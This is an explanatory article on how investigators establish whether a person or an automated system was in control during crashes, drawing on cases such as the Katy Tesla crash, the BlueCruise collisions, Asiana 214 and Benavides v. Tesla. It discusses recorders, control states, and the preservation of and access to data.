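# Establishing what an automated system was doing at the moment of an incident

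## The question investigators ask and the records that can answer it

When something goes wrong while a person and an automated system share a task, investigators have to establish which of the two was commanding what at that moment. The question comes up most often with cars, because many new ones can steer and hold their speed while a driver supervises. It arose decades earlier with pilots and autopilots, and it now arises with software that operates computers on a person's behalf. Wreckage and testimony rarely settle it, so investigators usually have to rely on data that the machine stored while it ran. Engineers designed most of those data stores for other purposes.

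In a typical dispute, the driver says the car was driving itself, while the manufacturer says the driver was in control. Both know more about the crash than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from the answer. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that a driver-assistance feature was on, while Tesla's self-driving chief said the driver had overridden it by flooring the accelerator, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The wreck is consistent with both accounts, because crushed metal and tyre marks can show roughly how fast a car was going and whether it braked, but the steering rack moves the same way whether a person or a motor turns it.

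Testimony can be right on one point and wrong on another. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, the driver of a Ford told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that crash together with a similar one in San Antonio, Texas. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), confirms from the car's data that the automation was on, but puts the speed at 72.4 mph.

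### Levels of automation

SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, and the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has adopted the scale. At Level 0, the car offers at most warnings and momentary help. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature, also known as partial automation, does both at once. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is engaged (switched on and permitted to command the car). A Level 3 system can issue a transition demand, a request that the person take over, and the person must then drive. A Level 4 system never needs a person to take over but works only under limited conditions, and a Level 5 system works everywhere. The important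 boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, because a person in the driver's seat is not driving while a Level 3 or higher system is engaged. At lower levels, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", in the words of the SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The automation level describes the feature in use, not the car, so a car can operate at several levels during one trip. The Ford in the San Antonio crash switched repeatedly between manual driving, adaptive cruise control (Level 1) and BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, during the part of its last trip that Ford's servers captured.

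The investigator's question is hard to answer at Level 2 because the system and the driver control the car together, while the driver remains responsible for all of the driving. The system steers and manages speed. The driver watches the road, handles whatever the system misses and must be ready to take over at any instant. BlueCruise lets the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off, so both can steer at the same time.

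SAE International defines each party's role by the system's design, regardless of what the party actually does, so a driver who neglects to watch the road "still has the role of driver". At Level 2, the human is therefore always the driver by role, but the car may be moving on the human's commands or the automation's, and this can change from one second to the next. Investigators need evidence to establish whose commands were moving the car at a given moment. Automatic emergency braking can also apply the brakes, although SAE leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. If a Level 2 car braked before impact, an investigator has to determine whether the driver, the partial automation or the emergency system applied the brakes.

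### The records

The model comes from aviation, where airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder samples the aircraft's motion, the positions of its controls and, on modern types, the modes of its autopilot. A mode is a named setting that determines what the automation will do and what it leaves to the person. The cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's speech and other flight deck sounds. Using both, investigators can compare what the automation was doing with what the pilots thought it was doing.

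Cars have no record this complete. Their nearest equivalent to a voice recorder is the driver-facing camera that some Level 2 systems use to check where the driver is looking. In each of the two Fords, this camera saved only one still image, from two seconds before impact. The rest of the evidence is spread across four kinds of record.

Almost every car has an event data recorder (EDR), usually in the airbag control module. It saves a few seconds of data around an impact when triggered by an event such as a violent deceleration or an airbag firing. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the latest amendment to the US rule on these devices, gives their main purpose as helping crash investigators understand how the vehicle was moving, including its speed, braking and throttle just before the crash. The rule does not require any data on automation. The amendment phases in a longer recording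 between 2028 and 2031, 20 seconds instead of 5, but the NTSB points out that a longer recording does not add the missing data.

An EDR can still support an inference. The San Antonio Ford held about 75 mph up a slight hill with nobody touching the accelerator, so some form of cruise control was almost certainly on. Those facts alone could not establish whether the car was also steering itself, which would make the system Level 2 rather than Level 1.

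That kind of detail, where it exists, is stored in the automation system's own modules. Ford's cars have one computer that processes data for BlueCruise and another that uses a camera to work out where the driver is looking. Both exist to run the feature, but they also save a short stretch of data when a crash or emergency braking triggers them. No US rule requires Ford to record this data or make it readable. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt it itself, using a supplier's special tool for the gaze module. The NTSB writes that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor local police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Investigators could therefore get this evidence only through Ford, which has an interest in any dispute over whether the driver or the system was in control.

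Telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly to its maker, survives whatever happens to the car, but it includes only what the maker chose to collect. Ford designed its telematics programs to evaluate BlueCruise in everyday use, and they do not transmit whether an airbag deployed. As a result, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after, when the NTSB called.

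Of the four, only the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) was designed with the control question in mind. Pimentel's *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders* (2025) quotes the definition from IEEE, an engineering standards body: a device or function that stores "timestamped flags" during automated driving. Each flag marks an event, such as the system switching on or off. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), the forum's working party on automated vehicles agreed that the device's purpose was to monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control. The working party accepted that people might also use the data to settle liability, but did not make that a primary goal. TRL, a British transport research company,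 compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's "black box". In June 2026 the UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists a DSSAD among the equipment that vehicles must carry.

The IEEE definition and the new UN rules for automated driving systems cover only Levels 3 to 5. Both leave out Level 2 cars, which are already on the road in large numbers and in which control is hardest to establish. European Union rules partly fill this gap by requiring EDRs to record the state of accident-avoidance systems, which the NTSB interprets as effectively capturing Level 2 operation. The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to reflect a vehicle's "control status". In 2026 the board dropped that recommendation,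 marked the response unacceptable, and asked NHTSA to add Level 2 data to the EDR rule instead.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. It does not assign fault, and federal regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". US law also bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A family suing a carmaker therefore cannot use the board's conclusion about who was in control as evidence, and must build its case from the underlying records and expert witnesses.

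NHTSA is a regulator that looks for defects, so it cares about patterns across a fleet at least as much as about any one crash. It has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected the use of driver assistance, according to Emirates 24/7. It also requires manufacturers to report any sufficiently serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it. The window is useful to a regulator because a system that hands back control just before impact may still have a defect. But it also includes crashes in which the driver had switched the system off 20 seconds earlier, so an entry in NHTSA's database does not establish that the system was in control at impact.

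In the same database, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain a gap that large, and points to differences in telematics. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents through telematics, whereas Ford's telematics programs were never meant to detect crashes. Anyone using these counts to compare the safety of the two companies' systems would mostly be comparing how well each company learns of its own crashes.

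Police and courts are the ones who assign fault. Police usually reach the records first, but their ability to use them varies. In San Antonio, police downloaded the airbag module's data themselves. In Pennsylvania, a state police officer contacted the NTSB a month after the crash to ask whether it had any experience with BlueCruise. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant generally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so two courts can properly reach different results from the same data. All of these inquiries can run at once. The Katy crash led to investigations by both agencies, a manslaughter charge against the driver (Covering Katy), and a lawsuit against Tesla by the dead woman's family (Transport Topics, 2026).

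### Control, cause and blame

These inquiries produce separate findings on control, cause and blame, and much of the public argument about automated cars comes from confusing them. Control means whose commands were taking effect at a given instant. Cause is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Blame is a judgment about what somebody owed to other people and failed to do, and it depends on law as well as facts.

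The San Antonio crash shows how much the answers about control and cause can differ. According to the data, BlueCruise was steering and holding the speed when the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, and neither the system nor the driver braked. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation screen, which stemmed from relying too heavily on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. The board made no finding on blame.

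The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose a system shuts off without warning halfway round a bend and the car leaves the road a second later. The driver was in control at impact only in the sense that the system was not, and few people would say the driver caused the crash.

The three findings also need different evidence. Good records with reliable timestamps can come close to establishing control by themselves. Establishing cause also requires a comparison with something that did not happen, which no recorder can store. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB used earlier test results to argue that if the Ford had been traveling at the posted 45 mph, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to soften the impact.

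### The same question about software

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as run a command or send a message. Agents often work under the account of the person they serve, with that person's permissions, so an ordinary log may record that the account deleted a file or sent a payment without recording whether the person or the agent did it. As with a Level 2 car, either the human or the system may have taken each action, and the human is nominally supervising the system.

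## Defining what it means for a system to be in control

Knowing whether an automated system was on is not enough to determine whether the system or a person was in control. A driver-assistance system can be on while the driver controls the speed with the pedals. It can also switch itself off half a second before a collision, too late for anyone to act, so a statement that it was off at impact can be true but misleading.

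It is more useful to ask whose command took effect on each control at each instant, and who initiated the last change of mode, because investigators can answer both questions from recorded data.

The question covers each control separately because the driver can control the speed while the system controls the steering, or the reverse. When a driver presses the accelerator while the system is holding the car's speed, the car typically follows whichever demand is larger. The driver sets the speed while the pedal demand exceeds the system's, and the system resumes control of speed when the driver releases the pedal. The automated steering may continue throughout. The words "took effect" matter because the driver and the system can both issue commands at once, and an investigator wants to identify the one that moved the car.

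The initiator of a change in control matters because the same control state can come about in opposite ways. If the data show a driver steering and braking manually in the last second before a crash, the driver may have seen a hazard and taken over, or the system may have disengaged and left the driver to deal with the situation. An investigator looking for a defect would treat those as very different events.

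### The control states

An automated system passes through a small number of states, which run roughly in the order of a trip.

| State | Meaning | Whose command takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The conditions for using the system do not hold, so the person cannot switch it on | The person's |
| Available | The person could switch the system on but has not | The person's |
| Engaged | The system is on and may command at least one control | The system's, on the controls that its mode covers |
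| Overridden | The system is still engaged, but a person's input displaces its command on at least one control | The person's on that control, and possibly the system's on the others |
| Transition demand issued | An automated driving system has requested that the person take over | The system's, until the person takes over or the system stops driving |
| Disengaged | The system was on and may no longer command any control | The person's, whether or not the person has noticed |
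| Faulted | The system has detected a failure that prevents it from working as designed | Depends on what failed |

Some of these states overlap. An overridden system is still engaged, and so is one that has issued a transition demand and is waiting for a response. A fault may disable one function and leave another running, as when a blinded camera ends automated steering but the car continues to hold its speed. "Disengaged" and "available" can look identical from the driver's seat, but a disengagement has a time and an initiator, and an investigator needs to know both.

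Level 2 systems also warn drivers to take the wheel. Such a warning resembles a transition demand, but it does not transfer responsibility, because the driver was already responsible for the driving.

People most often confuse "overridden" with "disengaged". When a driver overrides the automated speed control and then lifts off the accelerator, the system resumes controlling the speed, but if the driver lifts off after a disengagement, the car coasts and nobody steers it unless the driver does. The public argument over the crash in Katy, Texas, depended largely on this distinction, although few of the people arguing made it.

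### The Katy crash

On June 19, 2026, at about 8:03 p.m., a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street with a 30 mph limit and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account that the board may still revise, states that the driver "had engaged" Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's Level 2 system. It also states that he "manually overrode" FSD before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The two statements are compatible, since an overridden system is still engaged, but many people read them as a contradiction.

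The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving but told paramedics the car was on "Autopilot", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). He said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while Full Self-Driving also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Court records describe the car signaling and starting a turn, so Full Self-Driving was almost certainly in use.

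The sheriff's office at first said the car was operating "with an automated driving assistance system", as *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026) reported. An earlier version of that article said the car was in "autopilot mode". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, then wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" and was still pressing the accelerator after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe*. After downloading the car's data, investigators also alleged that the driver had overridden the system.

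Several news outlets made claims stronger than "overrode". Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026) paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that the system "wasn't engaged" at the time of the crash, then reproduced his post, which does not contain that claim. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reported that the NTSB had found that the acceleration "disabled" the system, but the board made no such finding. The headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (2026) described the car as "being steered by a human", although the NTSB's text does not mention who was steering. Shepardson's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) kept the word "overrode" but added that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action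 caused the crash, although the board has yet to determine the cause.

Without these additions, the driver and Tesla contradict each other less than the coverage suggested. He said the system was on, the company said he had overridden it, and the NTSB's preliminary text supports both statements. They disagree about whether he pressed the pedal while conscious.

The arrest affidavit and other court records allow a more detailed reconstruction. According to KPRC (2026), investigators had the driver's consent to download the airbag module's contents, camera footage, and data on steering, braking, accelerator position and speed. The table below applies the control question to the sequence of events that KPRC and FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* drew from the court records. It assumes that a human foot produced the pedal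 data.

| Moment | Speed | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows almost to a stop, and the driver presses the accelerator | Driver | Probably FSD |
| The left turn signal comes on and the wheel starts turning left | Probably FSD | FSD |
| The driver presses the accelerator, and the wheel starts turning right | Driver | Unknown |
| The pedal reaches 100% within six seconds and the car reaches 73 mph | Driver | Unknown |
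| The car hits a curb and leaves the ground | Nobody | Nobody |

The speed column is fairly well supported. Investigators found no sign that the driver braked in the final minute, and no stuck pedal, floor mat interference or mechanical fault. The first press of the pedal also shows why an override alone is weak evidence of recklessness. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* notes that many people who use the system nudge the accelerator at stop signs because they find the car slow to move off.

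Control of the steering is harder to establish. The press accounts of the court records describe the wheel turning right but don't identify who or what turned it. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) adds only that the car was supposed to turn left and that the driver did not try to turn away from the house. The driver may have pulled the wheel back, or the software may have abandoned a turn that the car was now going too fast to make. The wheel may also have moved without a command from either, because the front wheels of a moving car tend to straighten when nothing holds them in a turn.

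Electrek argues that FSD was steering until the driver, Butler, "cancelled its turn". But Electrek also says that pressing the accelerator changes the speed and leaves FSD steering. The pedal alone therefore does not explain why the wheel moved or show whether automated steering ended at that point. If FSD kept steering, it steered the car past the end of the road, where the NTSB notes that traffic has to turn right, at more than twice the speed limit. If Butler turned the wheel hard enough to disengage FSD, he was driving manually for the last few seconds. Steering data may well settle this, but nobody has published it.

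The board writes in its preliminary text that the override came "before the crash", but does not say how long before or whether FSD was still engaged at impact. It also does not mention whether the car issued any warning or tried to brake.

Whether the system was still steering matters most to the civil case. The dead woman's family is suing the driver for negligence and Tesla for defective design, according to Covering Katy News. Bloomberg News reported that the family claims, in part, that the automation failed to detect the end of the roadway and stop. That claim is easier to argue if the system was still steering. The family's lawyers told FOX 26 Houston that they intend to obtain the "collision snapshot" and reach their own conclusion. In ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), one of those lawyers describes the snapshot as data that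 the car sends to Tesla's servers.

The criminal charge depends more on the speed column and on what the driver meant to do. Prosecutors have cited his searches for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which bear on motive but not on the control state. He had not entered a plea when ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) appeared on July 16. As of that week, he was in jail with bond set at $150,000 and a court date of August 10, according to Covering Katy. The NTSB said in June 2026 that its final report would take 12 to 24 months, so its finding of probable cause is unlikely to appear before mid-2027.

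### On, but not controlling speed

Aviation investigators faced a related problem after Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed on July 6, 2013. The Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. According to AIN (2014), the pilots told investigators that they had set the autothrottle, which moves the engine thrust levers automatically, to hold 137 knots for landing. The airplane was flying at 103 knots three seconds before impact.

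Before the crash, the autothrottle was on and working but was not controlling airspeed. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* traces this to a chain of mode changes. The airplane was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Because the airplane was below the altitude set in the autopilot, the system started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That movement switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed the change.

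At 500 feet, the airspeed alone would have reassured the crew, because it had just fallen to the intended 137 knots. But the engines were still at idle, the airplane was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed only about 700, and the speed kept falling. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and then added thrust, according to NTSB slides on the accident, but by then the airplane could no longer climb away.

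A recorder that stored only whether the autothrottle was on would have supported the crew's mistaken belief that it was managing their speed. Examining each control separately shows that the pilot's command was the last to take effect on thrust, because he had moved the thrust levers to idle. He also unknowingly initiated the change to HOLD. The NTSB distinguished his action from his intention by including his "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" in the probable cause.

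The autothrottle could have resumed control of the speed without anyone turning it on again. According to the NTSB's slides, it resets to its speed mode whenever the autopilot and both flight directors (the displays that guide each pilot's flying) are off together. The crew never had both flight directors off at the same time, so for the rest of the approach the autothrottle was engaged in a mode that left the airspeed to the crew. Determining whether a system was in control therefore requires knowing its mode as well as whether it was engaged.

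Establishing what was in control did not settle the argument over responsibility in this case either, even though Boeing and the NTSB relied on the same mode data. According to AIN, Boeing emphasized that the autothrottle had not resumed speed control because of the pilots' actions and departures from procedure. The NTSB agreed that the crew had mismanaged the approach, but it said the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, was a contributing factor.

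The Katy driver, if his account is honest, made a similar mistake. He overrode the system's speed command with his foot while believing that the car was driving itself. A person's sincere belief about who was in control is therefore poor evidence of the control state, although it may matter a great deal when determining cause and blame.

### Time windows and late disengagement

Crash statistics usually count crashes in which the system was active within a set time before impact, such as the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting order, rather than determining whether it was in control. A car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time. The Katy crash falls within the window however the dispute over steering is resolved, because FSD had begun a turn seconds before the crash.

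Manufacturers can apply such a rule without first determining who was in control, which suits a regulator counting crashes across a fleet. If the share of crashes in which the automation played no part stays roughly steady, a rise in the count can still be a sign of a defect. An investigator looking at a single crash has no such trend to use and must find out what the system was doing in the last five seconds.

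The best-known evidence on late disengagement comes from EA22-002, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in June 2022, according to its closing summary, and has since closed it. At the time of the upgrade, the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash (Fortune, 2022).

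Others have repeated the finding more strongly than the data support. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* described "at least 16 separate instances" in which Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". But the finding was an average, so the time in some crashes could have been longer. If Autopilot had given up control half a second before impact in 15 of the crashes and eight seconds before in the other, giving that driver time to act, the average would still be about 0.97 seconds.

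Critics suspect that the figure reflects deliberate shutoffs. Streetsblog (2022) reported a widespread belief that companies such as Tesla often shut their systems off in the last second, giving a false impression of what happened. It also reported that NHTSA collects data on crashes with inactive systems for that reason. The criticism is valid if a report describes only the system's state at impact. A company could accurately say that its system "was not engaged at the time of the crash" even if the system had been driving the car toward a parked fire truck for ten seconds before it shut off.

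Investigators can largely resolve this problem by looking at the seconds before impact and asking who initiated the last change in control. For example, a car's system might control steering and speed at 60 mph, then abort 0.7 seconds before impact, ending its own control. This leaves the driver about 60 feet before the collision, but the car needs well over 100 feet to stop, even with the brakes already fully on. The abort changes who is in control at impact, but it probably makes very little difference to whether the crash happens.

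In its closing report on the investigation, NHTSA estimated that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 crashes. In 82% of the 135 incidents where the agency could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. An attentive driver would often have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so these figures are evidence against both the drivers and a system that let their attention lapse.

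The average does not show whether Tesla designed its software to disengage early to avoid blame, because it does not explain why any individual abort happened. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 crashes, and a system that disengages when emergency braking starts could produce the same average as one built to shift responsibility. Disengaging early would also have been a poor way to conceal the system's involvement, since NHTSA found the aborts and its reporting rule counts such crashes anyway.

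### Stating the question

An investigator can put the control question for any incident by filling in the following statement, once for each control:

> At [time, with its margin of error], the command taking effect on [control] came from [the person / the system / neither / an unknown source]. The system was in [state] and in [mode]. It last changed state or mode from [old] to [new] at [time], and [the person / the system / an unknown source] initiated the change. The evidence is [record or observation].

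"Unknown" is a proper answer, and it is more useful than a guess because it shows investigators which data to look for. For steering in the last six seconds at Katy, the command, the state and the initiator are all unknown from the public evidence. To fill in those entries, investigators would need the steering wheel torque, FSD's steering command and a log of the system's state, all time-stamped on the same clock.

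## Preserving the records and getting access to them

Investigators can work out whether a person or the automated system was in control only from records that survive the days after a crash and that somebody can decode. They have to find out that automation was involved, stop recorders from overwriting their data, remove and copy the right modules, and get whoever holds remote copies to keep them. These steps often fail for ordinary reasons, and nobody may notice the loss until years later.

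### Learning that automation was involved

The Ford driver in San Antonio told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on, but Ford heard of the crash only from his forum post two weeks later. It got the police report and notified NHTSA the next day, according to the NTSB. NHTSA now gives manufacturers five days from learning of such a crash to report it, so a company that finds out late can report long after the crash without breaking the rule.

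The NTSB has also started an investigation late. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The board learned of the crash through a defect investigation that NHTSA began on June 28, more than seven weeks later, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). By the time the board started its own investigation, the truck was back in service. Investigators found the trailer in July, after its owner had sold it to a salvage yard.

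The two Fords could report a crash automatically only in a limited way. Their 911 Assist feature, which is off by default, calls emergency dispatchers through the driver's paired cell phone after a crash. It made no call in San Antonio, and although it did call in Philadelphia, the data that reached Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

These gaps distort the national figures. Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports, the next highest manufacturer filed 99, and nine filed fewer than ten each. Yet other companies' systems are common. Among 2023 models from manufacturers that make up 80% of the US fleet, not counting Tesla, 54% had lane centering.

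About 74% of all the reports came from telematics, and 95% of those came from Tesla's. The NTSB's percentages imply that without any telematics reports, Tesla's share would drop from 85% to a little over half. Telematics therefore explains much of the gap between Tesla and other manufacturers. The rest could come from how many Teslas have the feature, how much their drivers use it or how well it works, but the counts don't show how much each contributes.

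In April, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require a telematic system in new cars capable of Level 2 driving, so that manufacturers learn of every crash they must report (recommendation H-26-2). This would fix the delay at Ford. Manufacturers would also usually know about a crash before any investigator did, which makes the rules on keeping and sharing data more important.

### Overwriting and power

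A recorder that runs continuously overwrites its oldest data. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 climbing out of Portland, Oregon. After the crew landed safely, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the latest two hours of sound, continued to run. Nobody pulled its circuit breaker in time, so it erased what the crew had said during the emergency. The flight data recorder, which keeps 25 hours, still had its record of the flight.

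Recordings are mostly lost this way after incidents that people survive, because a destroyed airplane soon stops powering its recorders. The NTSB had been asking for 25-hour voice recorders since 2018. In May 2024, Congress required them on US airliners and gave operators six years to install them on those already in service. A longer loop gives investigators more time, but somebody still has to stop the recorder before it overwrites the incident.

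Cars are less exposed to this problem. An EDR saves a short record when something triggers it, and the US rule requires the device to lock that record if an airbag deployed. But a later event can overwrite the record of a milder crash, and some vehicle computers keep writing data whenever they have power. At Williston, someone moved the truck the day after the crash, which made some of the crash data unavailable when a contractor downloaded the engine controller's data two days later.

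Cutting the power prevents that, but it can also destroy evidence. Some modules need a few moments of power after an impact to move data into permanent storage. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might explain why the BlueCruise module in San Antonio saved nothing about the crash. Police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it had at least some power, and the NTSB never established why the data was missing.

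The 2015 Tesla at Williston stored its logs on a memory card and uploaded them only occasionally, so anything recorded since the last upload existed only in the car. Investigators could recover that data by making the car upload again, which requires power, by connecting Tesla's maintenance equipment, or by removing the card. The safest course with a modern car is probably to let it finish saving, disconnect its power, and leave its computers off until someone has copied their memory, but police officers clearing a highway are unlikely to know this.

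### Copying and custody

Removing a module protects it from whatever happens to the car in the tow yard, but somebody then has to read it outside the car. The obvious method, connecting the module to a similar car and turning it on, is risky because a computer writes to its storage when it starts up. It may install an update or delete old files, and either can destroy the data the investigator needs.

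A forensic copy avoids this. A specialist reads the memory chip directly and copies every bit on it, including parts that the computer treats as empty. Those parts may hold deleted files, because a computer usually deletes a file by removing the entry that records its location and marking the space as free. The contents stay there until new data overwrites them, so the file can be recovered if the chip is copied soon enough. Turning the computer on before then may overwrite the file.

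The specialist also calculates a checksum, a short value computed from all the bits, which changes if the data changes. Anyone can later run the same calculation on a working copy to check that it matches the original. Investigators should do all analysis on a copy.

A custody record normally lists who held an item and when. For a computer, the record also needs to show each time anyone connected it or turned it on, and what software they used, because an officer can't tell what a module's processor is doing by watching the module.

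Investigators cannot seize a company's servers to get remote copies, so they usually start with a letter demanding that the company preserve the data, followed by a subpoena or court order if it will not hand the data over. A demand works only if it covers the right record, and an outsider may not know what records exist. Even a subpoena may not get the records. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB sent Google several subpoenas for the records of an internet phone number linked to the Ford driver's second phone, but Google had provided nothing by the time the board published its report.

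### Who owns the data and who can read it

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's EDR belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorization to access the data, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and some traffic safety research.

The Act covers only data that an EDR retains. It does not give the vehicle's owner title to a manufacturer's telematics data, or clearly settle who owns the logs in a separate automation computer. Owning data does not provide the means to decode it. Federal rules require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading EDRs is commercially available, but no such rule covers the automation modules. This is why San Antonio police could download the Ford's airbag module themselves.

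The Tesla in the Williston crash had no EDR that met the federal definition, and the law did not require one. A computer in the car logged steering angle, pedal position, speed and the state of the automation, but no commercial tool could read the data. The NTSB therefore depended on Tesla to extract the data with its own software and interpret them. Tesla supplied 53 variables and 42 types of error message covering the 42 hours before the crash.

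The board established from these records that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the system had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The driver last touched the controls 1 minute and 51 seconds before impact, when he raised the set speed to 74 mph. The car's memory card also contained camera images, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event.

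Tesla's help did not obviously bias the result in its favor. The board used the company's data to conclude that Autopilot's way of monitoring the driver was ineffective, and it named the system's design as a contributing factor in the probable cause. But investigators could not independently check that Tesla had extracted all the data or converted it correctly. The board concluded that nobody outside the manufacturer could independently analyze or verify such data, and it said much the same about Ford nine years later.

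### Benavides v. Tesla

The dispute over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, involved nearly all of these problems. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and then Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that the car should have warned McGee and that Tesla should not have allowed Autopilot to operate on that road.

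The missing record was a collision snapshot, a package of camera video and vehicle data that a Tesla assembles after a crash and sends to the company. The snapshot reached the company's server about three minutes after the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a chronology drawn from the trial transcript and openly hostile to Tesla. The server acknowledged receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily open. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes court testimony that marking the car's copy for deletion after an upload was standard practice for Teslas.

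Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for the crash data that May. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena: "Write me a letter and I'll tell you what to put in the letter." Riso used the lawyer's wording. Tesla sent him infotainment data with call logs, as well as a copy of the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

In June, Riso took the car's touchscreen computer and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center. A technician connected the touchscreen computer to another Tesla, copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never turned on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit. Riso had watched the technician the whole time but could not tell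 which computer was running.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in 2023. The company found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs but said it had no snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, strongly objected. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that turning it on would be a good way to destroy the evidence.

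The two sides eventually agreed on terms for a forensic copy. That October, greentheonly searched the copy and within minutes found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Tesla then accepted that it had held the data all along, but said it had made an honest mistake. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's explanation. Tesla's system normally indexes a snapshot by the Autopilot computer's ID number, then splits it into files indexed by trip number. Tesla said it had searched for both numbers, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It argued that this was negligence at worst, and that the plaintiffs were not harmed because they had all the data well before the trial.

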